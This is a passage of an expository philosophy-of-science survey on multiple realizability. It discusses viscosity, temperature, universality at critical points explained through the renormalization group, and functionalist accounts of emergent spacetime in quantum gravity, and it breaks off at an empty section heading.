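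They also allow for approximation. Lewis imagined his detective saying that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37. The story would then be true of nobody, but "Y" would still refer to the person who came closest to fitting it. Similarly, "viscosity" could refer to whatever comes closest to playing the role of ν. This helps only if there is a suitable candidate, and Knox and Wallace deny that there is an obvious one.

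The best candidate may be a formula that Melville Green and Ryogo Kubo derived in the 1950s. It gives a fluid's viscosity in terms of the size and duration of the random fluctuations in its internal stresses when it is at rest. Like dS/dE, the formula applies to many kinds of microscopic system. It holds for both air and water, even though drag arises differently in each.

Knox and Wallace have a general objection to such recipes. If any mathematical function of the lower-level quantities can count as a realizer, there will always be one, so the claim that something plays the role could not turn out false. Even the lookup table would have beliefs, because some function of its states would play their role. Causal-role functionalists could restrict which functions count, but Knox and Wallace doubt that any restriction that prevents this would still allow the standard examples in physics.

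Butterfield and Gomes had already discussed a similar problem. Set theory makes it easy to build artificial stand-ins for any structure, including one for cats made of prime numbers. They suggest requiring definitions to be short, natural and about the right subject matter, but admit that "short" and "natural" are vague. The Green-Kubo formula seems to meet these requirements about as well as dS/dE does, so the conclusion that water is a zombie liquid looks too strong. However, Newton had a theory of viscosity long before anyone could derive it from molecules, and he would not have been wrong about water if no neat formula had ever been found. Knox and Wallace can explain this more easily than their opponents.

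Their opponents have a stronger case in the geometry of space and time, where Butterfield and Gomes find their main examples. In special relativity, one can prove from facts about which events can influence which that, for a given observer, only one relation between events meets certain natural conditions on simultaneity. Showing that this role has exactly one occupant was a real achievement, but it doesn't follow that the role of viscosity has only one too.

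### Do gases, spins and radiation share anything physical?

In *Why Functionalism Is a Form of ‘Token-Dualism’*, Hemmo and Shenker reject an assumption both sides have made so far, that a purely physical thing can have a multiply realized property. They start from the microstate, which in classical mechanics is the exact position and velocity of every particle. If the microstate is everything there is, a special science can only pick out what they call an aspect of it and ignore the rest. The average kinetic energy of a gas is an aspect, because anyone who knew the microstate could calculate it.

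Suppose that a human, an octopus and a chair are all equally different from one another physically, but only the human and the octopus are in pain. Hemmo and Shenker ask what fact puts these two in the same kind and leaves out the chair. If they share a relevant physical aspect, pain is that aspect and isn't multiply realized. If they don't, each must contain something non-physical that makes it a case of pain. Hemmo and Shenker call this conclusion token-dualism, and it contradicts Fodor's token physicalism.

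They give a different account of money. Wampum and dollar bills may have nothing relevant in common, but people's brains respond to both in a way that they don't respond to chairs. The two cases therefore share a property of the whole system, made up of the object and a brain that has learned the local conventions. They argue that this account doesn't work for pain, because whether you are in pain would then depend on an outside observer.

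The three temperatures are a good test of the argument. The microstates of the three systems have different aspects: the average kinetic energy of the gas, the proportion of spins in the upper state, and the energy density of the radiation. The systems share a value of dS/dE, but that quantity depends on how many other microstates each system could have been in. Hemmo and Shenker emphasize that a measurement interacts only with the actual microstate, and mention that philosophers disagree about whether temperature has a shared aspect.

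If an aspect can depend on the laws governing a system as well as on its actual microstate, then the gas, the spins and the radiation do share an aspect, because the laws and the system's energy together fix dS/dE. Temperature is then a single physical property. Block's warning in *Troubles with Functionalism* that differences in microscopic structure don't by themselves show that temperature isn't a microphysical quantity is compatible with this. But functionalists can then say the same about pain. A machine table also describes what a system would do in states it isn't in, and the system's physical state and the laws fix that too. A human and an octopus with the same functional organization would share an aspect, and nothing non-physical would be involved. Hemmo and Shenker would call this an identity theory, but Putnam could accept it, since he was arguing against the claim that pain is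 a physical-chemical state of the brain.

If instead only the actual microstate counts, the argument implies that spins at 300 K contain something non-physical. It is much easier to believe that the argument is wrong. It doesn't help to treat temperature like money and say that it belongs to each system together with a thermometer, because gas and radiation at the same temperature stay in balance even with no thermometer present.

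## Fluids and magnets at their critical points

Water and molasses obey the same equation of flow, but each has its own viscosity, which physicists have to measure or calculate from the molecules. Near their critical points, substances that differ just as much also share some numerical values.

### One exponent for xenon and a magnet

Suppose someone heats water in a strong, sealed vessel that is partly full. The liquid expands and the vapour above it gets denser. At 374 °C and about 220 times atmospheric pressure the two densities become equal, and the surface between liquid and vapour disappears. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide reaches its own at 31 °C and a third of that pressure. Let t be the distance below the critical temperature Tc, as a fraction of Tc. Close to the critical point, the density gap follows a power law:

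ρ_liquid − ρ_gas ∝ t^β

Physicists call the power β a critical exponent.

In 1945 the chemist E.A. Guggenheim compared eight fluids: neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. Their critical points range from −229 °C for neon to 17 °C for xenon. When he divided each temperature by the fluid's critical temperature and each density by its critical density, the measurements fell on a single curve. The philosopher Robert Batterman uses this curve in *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) to illustrate universality, the physicists' term for microscopically different systems sharing the same large-scale behaviour.

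Guggenheim's formula for the gap was (ρ_liquid − ρ_gas)/ρc = 3.5 t^(1/3), where ρc is the critical density. The gap is about 0.75 of the critical density at one per cent below the critical temperature, and 0.35 at 0.1 per cent below. The eight fluids share the factor 3.5 as well as the exponent because their molecules are small, nearly round and attract one another in similar ways. Water doesn't fit the curve, but it has the same exponent near its critical point, so universality concerns the exponent rather than the factor.

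Magnets also have a critical point, the temperature at which they lose their magnetization. In a uniaxial magnet, the spins can point only one way or the other along a single axis. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek measured a uniaxial crystal of manganese fluoride, in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. The magnetization of each set of spins pointing the same way vanished at 67 K, with an exponent of about 0.335. Experiments on fluids in the 1970s that got closer to the critical point found values near 0.325. By 2024 theorists had calculated the exponent as 0.32642, using the symmetries of a system at its critical point to rule out other values.

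Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, adds a third kind of system. In some alloys, atoms of two elements alternate in a regular pattern that breaks down at a critical temperature, and the degree of order vanishes with the same exponent. Fluids, magnets and these alloys all realize this exponent, and experimenters have measured many such systems.

Not every critical point has this exponent. Physicists group systems into universality classes. For systems with short-range forces, the class depends only on the number of dimensions of space and the number of components in the order parameter, the quantity that is zero above the critical temperature and nonzero below it. A fluid's density gap has one component, while a magnetization that can point in any direction has three.

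| Dimensions | Components | Examples | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | very thin magnetic films with one axis | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | liquid and vapour, uniaxial magnets, some alloys | 0.326 |
| 3 | 2 | superfluid helium, which flows without viscosity | 0.349 |
| 3 | 3 | magnets whose spins can point any way, such as nickel | 0.369 |

Neighbouring rows are easy to confuse. Using data from 1971, Batterman puts superfluid helium in the same class as carbon dioxide and xenon because their exponents agree within experimental error. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, similarly use water and iron as an example of a shared exponent, which they give as about 0.35. Rodriguez correctly puts superfluid helium and magnets like nickel outside the class of ordinary fluids. When measurements aren't precise enough to separate two kinds, philosophers looking for one kind with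 many realizers can mistake the two for one.

### Droplets inside droplets

At ordinary temperatures, a molecule affects only nearby molecules. The distance over which fluctuations are correlated is called the correlation length. As a fluid approaches its critical point, this length grows far beyond the range of the forces between molecules. The fluid then contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapour inside larger droplets, with no typical size. Many are big enough to scatter light, so a transparent fluid turns milky.

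A power law suits such a system because, like the system, it has no built-in scale. As Franklin (2019) points out in *Universality Reduced*, multiplying the distance by a given factor changes the quantity by the same proportion whatever the starting distance. An exponential doesn't have this property.

Before the 1970s physicists mostly relied on mean-field theory, which replaces the influence of a molecule's or spin's neighbours with an average. It predicts β = ½ for fluids and magnets alike, in any number of dimensions. The prediction is wrong because averages miss the fluctuations that dominate near the critical point. But because the theory already predicted a shared exponent, finding one was not surprising in itself. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, emphasize that physicists already had a theory in which microscopic detail didn't matter. Physicists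 lacked an explanation of why the exponents depend on the number of dimensions and components but on little else.

Physicists could not calculate behaviour at the critical point directly, because fluctuations at every scale from the molecule to the container contribute at once. Leo Kadanoff suggested a way round this in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson developed it into the renormalization group.

### Zooming out

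The simplest system to try it on is the Ising model, a grid with a spin of +1 or −1 at each site. Two neighbours have energy −J if they agree and +J if they don't. Only the ratio K = J/kT matters, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. When K is large, the system is cold and the spins mostly line up, and when K is small, heat scrambles them. The model can also represent a crude fluid, with +1 for a small cell that contains a molecule and −1 for an empty one.

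The method has five steps:

1. **Coarse-grain.** Divide the grid into blocks of, say, three by three spins, and replace each block with one spin by majority vote.
2. **Rescale.** Shrink the picture until the block spins are as close together as the original spins were.
3. **Follow the couplings.** Work out how strongly the block spins must interact for the large-scale behaviour to stay the same. New couplings usually appear, for example between diagonal neighbours.
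4. **Find the fixed point.** Repeat the first three steps and look for couplings that they leave unchanged.
5. **Sort the details.** Near the fixed point, some small differences in the couplings grow with each repetition and others shrink. Physicists call the first sort relevant and the second sort irrelevant.

An approximation due to Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff makes this simple enough to do by hand in two dimensions. It thins out the spins instead of letting them vote. Keep every second row and every second column of the grid. The discarded lines had couplings too, so add each of these to the nearest line that remains, where the strength becomes 2K. This is the inaccurate step. On the remaining lines, every second spin now has only two neighbours. Add up the statistical weights of that spin's two possible values. The total is 2 cosh 4K if its neighbours agree and 2 if they disagree, so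 agreement is cosh 4K times as likely. If the two neighbours were coupled directly with strength K', agreement would be e^(2K') times as likely. Setting these equal gives

K' = ½ ln cosh 4K

The equation has a fixed point at K ≈ 0.305. The next table shows what happens to two systems that start close to it.

| Steps | Start just above | Start just below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.292 |
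| 4 | 0.348 | 0.269 |
| 6 | 0.437 | 0.211 |
| 8 | 0.745 | 0.096 |

A system just below its critical temperature and one just above it look almost the same up close. Seen from further and further away, the first looks colder and more orderly, and the second looks hotter and more random. The critical point is the fixed point between them, where the system looks statistically the same from any distance.

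The exact critical value for this model is 0.441, so the approximation is about 31% too low, which makes the critical temperature 45% too high. In the same approximation, the distance from the fixed point grows by a factor of 1.68 at each step, while the correlation length, counted in grid spacings, halves. The correlation length therefore grows as t^(−ν), with ν = ln 2/ln 1.68, or about 1.34, compared with the exact value of 1. More careful versions of the method are far more accurate, but this one shows that an exponent comes from the rate at which nearby systems move away from the fixed point.

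It also shows why dimension matters. A chain of spins has no discarded lines whose couplings could reinforce the others. The same calculation is exact for the chain and gives K' = ½ ln cosh 2K, which is always less than K. At any temperature above absolute zero, the chain is therefore disordered at large enough scales and has no critical point.

A real system needs many couplings to describe it, and these can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Repeating the steps moves the point along a path. For ordinary fluids and uniaxial magnets, only two differences from the critical fixed point are relevant. In a magnet these are the temperature and the external magnetic field, and in a fluid they amount to the temperature and the pressure. This is why an experimenter must adjust exactly two things to bring water to its critical point. The other differences between xenon and manganese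 fluoride fade as one zooms out. Even the slowest to fade shrinks by over two fifths each time the scale doubles. All the systems whose paths lead to the same fixed point form one universality class.

### Batterman's answer to Fodor

In *Multiple Realizability and Universality* (2000), Batterman argued that physicists had already solved a puzzle like Fodor's about why different realizers behave alike. He took universality to be multiple realizability in physics. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) describes his general method as finding reasons to ignore a system's microscopic details. Batterman thought the same strategy could explain how pain and other kinds in the special sciences have dissimilar realizers.

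Batterman uses rainbows to distinguish two questions. One is why a particular rainbow has the spacing it has, and the answer may mention the size and shape of the raindrops. The other is why rainbows have the same pattern although the drops differ. Answering the first question for every rainbow in history would not answer the second. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher on the same point. Fisher wrote that if a big enough computer solved the basic equations of quantum mechanics for a magnet and produced the right exponent, we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

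The renormalization group explanation improves on Sober's reply to Fodor that separate derivations still explain a law, though in a less unified way. Batterman (2014) argues in *Reduction and Multiple Realizability* that Sober's argument misses the point of multiple realizability. He seems right in this case. Eight separate calculations for Guggenheim's eight fluids would give no reason to expect the same exponent in a ninth fluid, or in a magnet. The renormalization group does, and later measurements have confirmed that expectation.

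It also deals with Kim's worry about jade. As with temperature, physicists can say in advance when evidence from one realizer applies to another. The exponent measured in xenon carries over to any uniaxial magnet with short-range forces, but it doesn't carry over to nickel, and xenon's critical temperature carries over to nothing else. Unlike the carcinogens in Sober's example of smokers, the molecules in a fluid make no difference to a prediction of its critical exponent once we know its class:

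Pr(exponent | class and molecular details) = Pr(exponent | class)

The extension to minds is much weaker. To apply the strategy to pain, somebody would have to define a way of zooming out from neurons and show that it shrinks the differences between octopus and mammal nervous systems but preserves whatever makes both animals' states pain. Nobody has done this, and brains, unlike fluids, have important structures at particular scales, such as cells and circuits. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, warns that it would be naive to expect explanations from the physics of fluids and solids to transfer automatically to other fields. But he does take a useful hint from them, to look for structures at a scale between the smallest parts and the whole.

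Critical phenomena also may not pass Polger and Shapiro's test for multiple realization, which discounts differences like the colour of a corkscrew. The renormalization group shows that most differences between xenon and a magnet have no bearing on the exponent. The better this explanation works, the more those differences resemble differences in colour. Someone who counts this as multiple realization can answer that attraction between molecules and alignment of spins produce the two power laws, just as a corkscrew's levers pull the cork. Franklin (2019), in *Multiple Realisation Explained*, rejects Polger and Shapiro's conclusion that genuine cases are rare. He thinks that they are commonplace, with electrical conductors as a simple example, and that scientists can explain them with a special kind of reductive explanation.

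### Is the explanation just a list of shared features?

Alexander Reutlinger thinks there is nothing unusual about this sort of explanation. According to Batterman, he holds that physicists explain the common behaviour of different systems by pointing to features the systems share. Fluids and uniaxial magnets have the same exponents because both have three dimensions and a one-component order parameter. Marc Lange similarly holds that the Ising model can help to explain the behaviour of real fluids, though it looks nothing like them, because it has the right dimension and symmetry. He cites Fisher's remark that a good model is like a caricature, which exaggerates the important features and drops the rest.

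Batterman replies that this leaves out the hard part, which is showing that dimension and symmetry are the features that matter and that changing anything else, within limits, leaves the exponent the same. Xenon and manganese fluoride share many other features, including being made of atoms.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Saatsi and Reutlinger say that the achievement was to show why the exponents depend on dimension and symmetry, which is what Batterman says an explanation must do. They still disagree about whether the explanation lies in the shared features or in the demonstration that those features matter. Rodriguez separates two things that one might want to explain. Assigning xenon to its class is enough to explain why it has an exponent of 0.326, but explaining why such classes exist at all requires the renormalization group. Reutlinger's account fits the first task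 well, and Batterman's objection concerns the second.

Rodriguez also compares critical phenomena with two more familiar models. The ideal gas model applies to many gases because they are physically alike, with small molecules far apart. The harmonic oscillator model applies to things as different as pendulums and electrical circuits because the same mathematics describes them. On his account, the explanation of critical phenomena combines both kinds of similarity, which is why physicists can use it without knowing the microscopic details. The history of the Ising model supports this account. Physicists invented it in the 1920s to explain magnetism, judged it a failure, and now use it to calculate exponents for fluids.

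Reutlinger has argued separately that the explanation isn't causal, because it works by discarding causes and doing mathematics on what is left. Sullivan, in *Universality Caused*, finds the argument inconclusive. Physicists also use mathematics to work out what happens when one billiard ball hits another, and nobody thinks this stops the collision from being a cause. If Sullivan is right, the renormalization group may give unusually selective causal information.

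### Infinite systems

Each step in the worked example halves the correlation length but leaves a fixed point unchanged. The correlation length at a fixed point must therefore equal half of itself, so it is either zero or infinite, and at a critical fixed point it is infinite. No sample of xenon has an infinite correlation length, because no sample is infinitely large. A theory of atoms might therefore seem unable to account for the method.

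Batterman and Margaret Morrison both concluded that physicists can't reduce the explanation of universality to the theory of a sample's atoms. Morrison argued that the renormalization group is the only way to explain universal behaviour and that its fixed points require an infinite system. Batterman, more modestly, accepts that the theory of atoms correctly describes what fluids are made of but denies that it explains why different fluids behave alike at their critical points.

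Saatsi and Reutlinger grant that the explanation needs fixed points, but deny that this commits anyone to something over and above atoms. On their view, to explain something is to show how it would have differed if other things had been different. With the renormalization group, we can work out how the exponents would have differed in a flat film, in a magnet with freely turning spins, or with long-range forces. We can't work out how they would have differed with a different fixed point, because the fixed point isn't something that could vary from sample to sample. It is a tool for calculation, or in John Norton's phrase one of the "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties". The calculation requires only that a sample pass close to the fixed point and then move away, as real samples near their critical points do, and as both columns of the table do.

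This is a good answer to Morrison but a weaker one to Batterman, who was talking about explanation. Saatsi and Reutlinger admit that they haven't fully explained in terms of atoms why the paths converge as they do. They suspect that requiring this for reduction would make irreducibility too easy to establish. In the eighteenth century nobody could take a walk that crossed each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once, because of how the bridges connected the parts of the city. One can't derive this from the physics of the stone and timber either. If that makes the explanation irreducible, then irreducible explanations are very common, and critical phenomena aren't unusual in having them.

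### Explaining scale invariance from the molecules up

Franklin tries to supply what Saatsi and Reutlinger leave out. He agrees that the renormalization group gives the best explanation of universality and that nobody should replace it with a molecular one. But he thinks a higher-level explanation is reducible if we can use the lower level to derive or explain everything it relies on, including why it can leave out details. The explanation of universality relies on systems at their critical points looking the same at different scales, so he sets out to explain this similarity from the behaviour of molecules.

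In an ordinary boiling kettle, turning liquid into vapour takes extra energy, the latent heat, which goes into pulling molecules apart. The latent heat falls to zero as the fluid approaches its critical point, where the molecules' motion is enough to overcome their attraction. At this point the fluid also becomes extremely easy to compress. Bubbles and droplets can then form and grow with almost no extra energy, so they occur in all sizes. Similarly, patches of reversed spins in a magnet take too much energy to spread until the magnet reaches its critical temperature. At its critical point, each system looks the same over a wide but finite range of scales. Franklin therefore treats the infinite system as a convenient approximation to a large finite one.

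Franklin admits that his argument is qualitative. Theories of how bubbles form in water make accurate predictions at lower temperatures, but they don't yet extend to the critical point. His argument also explains why details stop mattering in a given fluid more clearly than it explains why a fluid and a magnet end up with the same number. To explain the shared number, he still relies on their shared dimension and symmetry, which he assumes can themselves be reduced.

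In earlier work he had claimed that only Wilson's version of the renormalization group explains universality. This version starts with a formula for the energy of the order parameter at an intermediate scale, adds terms to represent the details of a particular system, and shows that these terms fade at larger scales. Batterman objects that the starting formula assumes much of what one wanted to explain, because it already includes the right dimension and symmetry and leaves out the atoms. He argues that only Kadanoff's method of blocks, which starts from the microscopic interactions, can justify the formula. This is a fair criticism, but physicists usually apply the block method to models like Ising's, which also leave out nearly everything that distinguishes xenon from a magnet.

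Butterfield and Bouatta agree with Batterman that universality is multiple realizability, and they count having an exponent of a certain value as a functional property. But like Sober, they think multiple realizability is no obstacle to reduction. Each microscopic description leads to its own derivation of the large-scale behaviour, with the rules for zooming out acting as bridge laws. The derivation is approximate in the way that Nagel came to allow. Because the same rules work for a whole class of systems, the result is a unified family of reductions.

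They also warn philosophers against crediting the renormalization group alone. Physicists were averaging over microscopic details and recovering the same large-scale behaviour from different starting points long before the 1970s.

Nothing connected the physical laws in Fodor's schema, but physicists found a connection in critical phenomena by studying the lower-level theory. Batterman can fairly say that no single derivation would have revealed this connection, and Butterfield and Bouatta that it consists entirely of derivations. On either view, Fodor was right that the details don't matter to the higher-level law, but wrong to expect that physics couldn't explain why.

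Woodward gives a reason to think these verdicts are compatible. He calls a theory autonomous to the extent that it can explain its subject without information from another theory, and he argues that this is largely independent of whether one can derive it from the other. Autonomy comes in degrees. For example, an engineer who wants to know how steep the density curve of xenon is near its critical point needs information about the molecules to find Tc and the size of the gap, but needs to know only that xenon is an ordinary three-dimensional fluid to find the exponent.

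## Spacetime as whatever plays the spacetime role

Physicists know that xenon consists of atoms, so they could look to the atoms to explain why so many details don't matter at its critical point. But they don't know what the lower-level details of spacetime are. Some philosophers have therefore started by specifying the role spacetime plays, and they count whatever turns out to play that role as spacetime.

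A precedent comes from quantum mechanics, which describes N particles by a single wavefunction on a mathematical space of 3N dimensions, three for each particle. David Albert defends the view that the wavefunction is all there is, so tables and chairs must come from something that isn't in three-dimensional space. He argues that to be a table is to have a certain place in the network of causes and effects, and that the wavefunction changes over time in a way that reproduces this network. David Wallace recovers everyday objects in a similar way, on the interpretation in which the wavefunction describes many worlds. For Wallace, one theory instantiates another if a fairly simple map takes histories allowed by the first to histories that approximately obey the second. In this sense, the quantum physics of the solar system's molecules instantiates Newton's theory of planets as moving points.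 Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, argues that this relation is too easy to satisfy to be enough on its own. Ordinary mechanics also instantiates a version of itself with an arbitrary speed limit of 1,000 metres per second, and nobody thinks that new objects emerge there.

### Whatever fixes the inertial frames

Eleanor Knox proposes that something plays the spacetime role if it "describes the structure of the inertial frames". An inertial frame is a standpoint from which bodies free of forces move in straight lines at constant speed and the laws of physics take an especially simple form. Knox builds on Harvey Brown, who argued that calling the metric geometrical isn't enough to connect it with lengths and times. In his view, the metric gives the lengths of rods and the times on clocks only because the laws of matter make rods and clocks behave accordingly.

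In general relativity, no frame is inertial everywhere. If a lift's cable snaps, the passengers see their dropped keys float beside them, and so do passengers in a falling lift on the other side of the earth, but the two lifts accelerate relative to each other. Around any single event, however, one can choose coordinates in which the metric has the values it has in special relativity and its rate of change is zero. These coordinates are the local inertial frames, and the metric alone determines which they are. It remains to show that matter respects them. Ferreiro, Fleuren and Martens (2026), in *Deflating the Spacetime–Matter Dichotomy*, give the main steps for dust, a fluid without pressure:

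1. The left side of the Einstein field equations has zero divergence whatever the metric is, as a matter of mathematics. The right side must therefore have zero divergence too, so ∇_a T^ab = 0. This expresses the local conservation of energy and momentum, and ∇ is the derivative that the metric defines.
2. For dust of density ρ and spacetime velocity u, the stress-energy tensor is ρu^a u^b.
3. Substituting this gives u^b ∇_a(ρu^a) + ρu^a ∇_a u^b = 0. The first term points along the velocity and the second at right angles to it, so each must be zero.
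4. Hence u^a ∇_a u^b = 0, which means that the dust doesn't accelerate by the metric's standard. In a local inertial frame it moves in a straight line at constant speed.

An electromagnetic field pushes charged dust off these paths but doesn't affect uncharged dust, so it doesn't fix a standard of motion for everything. The metric field does, so on Knox's definition it is spacetime. Knox adds that whatever plays the role need not be fundamental, so the metric can still be spacetime even if general relativity is only an approximation to a deeper theory.

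James Read and Tushar Menon object, in *The limitations of inertial frame spacetime functionalism*, that what fixes the inertial frames need not be what rods and clocks measure. Knox's definition is attractive because we expect one thing to play both roles, but Read and Menon describe five cases in which the same thing doesn't play both. Free fall shows which paths are straight, but not how long a second is. If two kinds of clock fell in the same way but ticked at different rates in a strong field, they would pick out the same inertial frames but give different times. One could instead define spacetime as whatever rods and clocks measure. David Chalmers suspects that the choice is largely verbal, and that we could simply distinguish an inertial notion of spacetime from an operational one.

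### Evidence without space and time

Knox developed her definition for general relativity and its classical rivals. Many theories of quantum gravity raise a harder problem, because their basic ingredients seem not to be in space or time. Yet the evidence for any physical theory seems to consist of things at places and times, such as a pointer resting on 5 at noon. If nothing is located in space or time, no pointer ever rested on 5, and the theory has undermined its own evidence. In *The emergence of space and time*, Wüthrich (2018) calls a theory empirically incoherent if its truth would undermine the conditions necessary for confirming it.

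Alyssa Ney thinks the threat is serious for theories without fundamental time, but not for those that lack only fundamental space. Confirming a theory takes time, since someone has to make a prediction and later check it, but she sees no comparable need for space to be fundamental. Albert's wavefunction theory would then escape the threat, because the wavefunction changes over time, but a theory of gravity without time would not. Wüthrich replies that neither space nor time needs to be fundamental, as long as both emerge at the scales on which people do science.

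To show how they could emerge, Lam and Wüthrich (2018), in *Spacetime is as spacetime does*, adapt a model of reduction from Kim:

1. Define spatiotemporal properties, such as location, distance, duration and dimension, by their functional roles.
2. Explain how the basic entities of the quantum theory can fill these roles.

If both steps succeed, the pointer really was on 5 at noon, because being at a place and time only requires that something fill the right role. The observation then supports the theory in the usual way. Physicists need to recover only the features of spacetime that matter to the evidence, not every detail of a smooth manifold. Knox accepts the metric as the realizer, even if it arises from something deeper, and so does not explain how it arises. Lam and Wüthrich instead want the deeper entities to be the realizers.

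Tuveri's *Beyond the Metric* (2026) makes the second step more demanding. The evidence for general relativity comes from clocks, mirrors, light signals and detectors, which physicists normally take for granted, but in quantum gravity these also have to emerge. Tuveri therefore requires a theory to recover devices stable enough to measure with, signals that can connect them, records that last, and results that don't depend on an arbitrary choice of description. A theory could yield the right metric without explaining how measurements of it are recorded.

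### Order without distance

In causal set theory, the world fundamentally consists of events whose only feature is that some precede others, with only finitely many events between any two. The theory has no fundamental distances or durations. It also has no fundamental space, because events that make up space at a single moment could not precede one another and so would have no relations to one another.

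The theory is inspired by a theorem that David Malament proved in 1977. In any reasonably well-behaved spacetime of general relativity, knowing which events could influence which others is enough to determine the whole geometry except for its scale. Causal set theorists hope to get the scale by counting events. For them, a causal set resembles a spacetime if one could scatter its events evenly through that spacetime so that one event precedes another if and only if something no faster than light could travel from the first to the second. The spacetime must also have no features finer than the gaps between the events.

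Lam and Wüthrich use dimension as an example of their two steps. The number of dimensions of space makes a difference to the laws of physics, such as Newton's law of gravity, which gives it a functional role. The second step is to find something in the ordering of events that can play that role. David Meyer worked on this problem in a 1988 thesis. Among all the events between an earlier and a later one, the proportion of pairs in which one event precedes the other depends on the dimension. In a flat spacetime, it is about half with one dimension of space, about 23% with two, and 10% with three, because more pairs are too far apart for either event to affect the other. Someone who knew only the ordering could therefore estimate the dimension.

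The rest of the programme has large gaps. Nearly all large causal sets consist of three layers of events and don't resemble any spacetime, so theorists have to add rules about how a causal set grows to exclude them. Nobody has proved that a single causal set can't approximate two very different spacetimes, and the theory isn't yet a quantum theory.

### Weaving a space

Loop quantum gravity has a richer fundamental structure. Its basic states are spin networks, which are graphs with numbers attached to their nodes and links. On the natural reading, a node is a grain of space and its number gives the grain's volume, while the number on a link gives the area of the surface between two neighbouring grains.

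The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysics of Quantum Gravity* gives several reasons not to identify a spin network with space or spacetime. The state of the world would generally be a quantum superposition of networks, with no definite geometry. Grains that are neighbours in the network may correspond to regions that are far apart in the resulting space, a mismatch physicists call disordered locality. The equations that should govern how the networks change seem to lack a time variable. Many networks probably don't correspond to any space.

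Lam and Wüthrich discuss a class of spin networks called weave states. The areas and volumes in a large region of such a network add up to nearly the same totals as in an ordinary curved space. The error is roughly the Planck length, the scale at which quantum gravity should matter, divided by the size of the region. For a region a millimetre across, that is about one part in 10³². A weave state therefore plays the roles of area and volume extremely well.

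Location is a separate role. Lam and Wüthrich argue that in general relativity, being located means coinciding with, or being next to, other physical things, because there is no fixed background to locate things against. A weave state could have all the right areas and volumes but so many links between distant regions that nothing in it played this role. The problem of empirical coherence would then be real for that state, but it would not undermine the idea that spacetime can emerge. Lam and Wüthrich expect this kind of disorder to be mild. Their example covers only space, because physicists have not solved the equations that would extend it to time.

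Many spin networks could satisfy the conditions for the same weave, and many causal sets could approximate the same spacetime. Wüthrich calls this multiple realization but notes that the structures don't differ in kind. Lam and Wüthrich have the same doubt about spin networks. Polger and Shapiro's test would probably exclude these cases as ordinary variation within one kind.

### Spacetime zombies

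Lam and Wüthrich consider an objection modelled on the philosophical zombie. Suppose that two worlds are alike in every non-spatiotemporal respect, and that all the same things seem to happen in them at the same places and times, but the basic stuff has genuinely spatial and temporal properties in only one of them. The other contains a mere spacetime zombie. If such a world is possible, playing the spacetime role isn't enough to be spacetime. This case differs from the zombie liquids that Knox and Wallace discussed, in which nothing filled the role of viscosity. Here something fills the spacetime role, but the objector thinks a further ingredient is missing.

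The reply is that the parallel argument about pain is persuasive because people know by introspection how pain feels. The defender of an extra spatial ingredient, in Knox's words, "has only metaphor". Once a theory has accounted for the order of events, the distances between them and how long they last, it is hard to say what could be left over. Lam and Wüthrich also doubt that a zombie world is possible, and a constitutive functionalist would deny it. The reply is good for space but weaker for time, because many people think they are directly aware of time passing, much as they are of pain.

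Ney has a less fanciful version of the worry. A hologram of a chair has many of the features of a chair, but it isn't one. A wavefunction might likewise share features with three-dimensional objects without constituting them, and the same could be said of spin networks and space. Lam and Wüthrich answer that the hologram fails to play the whole role because it doesn't interact with other objects as a chair does. For example, nobody can sit on it. That reply works for the hologram, but Ney could fairly ask for an example in which something plays the whole role and there is independent reason to think that it constitutes the object.

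David Yates objects to using functionalism against the charge of empirical incoherence. He argues that if the world isn't fundamentally spatiotemporal, our concepts of place and time don't reveal the nature of the properties they refer to, and that a functional definition can't fix this. Wüthrich responds that nothing remains to be done once physicists have shown how the basic entities come to appear spatiotemporal in every testable way. This restates functionalism more than it defends it, so it probably won't persuade someone who shares Yates's worry.

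### How close is close enough?

The error in a weave state is tiny but not zero. Baron (2022), in *Spacetime*, asks what this means for functionalists who take the spacetime role from general relativity. The metric in general relativity is continuous, while the structures in loop quantum gravity are more like a geodesic dome, which approximates a curved surface with flat triangles. A builder can make a dome as close to smooth as anyone likes by using smaller triangles, but loop quantum gravity has a smallest scale. Strictly speaking, then, nothing in the theory plays the role, and functionalists have to say that something comes close enough to playing it.

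Lam and Wüthrich seem to suggest that the deeper theory should reproduce all the evidence for general relativity. Baron tests this standard with an invented theory, which is general relativity plus an aether, an undetectable substance that fills all of space and is at absolute rest. The invented theory makes exactly the same predictions as general relativity, so any theory that reproduces the evidence for one reproduces it for the other. By this standard, loop quantum gravity would therefore realize the aether as well as spacetime.

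Other standards have similar problems. One could require the deeper theory to explain everything the higher-level theory explains, or to match it on what would have happened under different conditions. But Baron can stipulate that the aether explains nothing and makes no difference to anything. Requiring each item in the higher-level theory to have its own approximate counterpart would exclude the aether, but we would then need to know how similar a counterpart must be, which is the original question. Mathematical approximation has the same problem.

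Baron doesn't consider the argument decisive, and its force depends on wanting a precise standard. Functionalists about pain have never said exactly how closely a state must fit the pain role, and Lewis accepted a near fit. This vagueness doesn't matter in clear cases. A weave state matches a classical area with a known, tiny error, while nothing in loop quantum gravity even roughly resembles an aether.

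Baron proposes giving up the claim that anything realizes spacetime as a whole and asking instead which of its functions something performs. The function that matters for evidence is giving things locations, and structures other than spacetime can do this. Colours, for example, have locations in a colour space, where red is nearer to orange than to green. If the discrete geometry of loop quantum gravity locates pointers and detectors well enough, the theory isn't empirically incoherent, whether or not we call that geometry spacetime. In practice this is close to what Lam and Wüthrich recommend, since they too require only the functions that bear on the evidence.

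### Does the word "functional" add anything?

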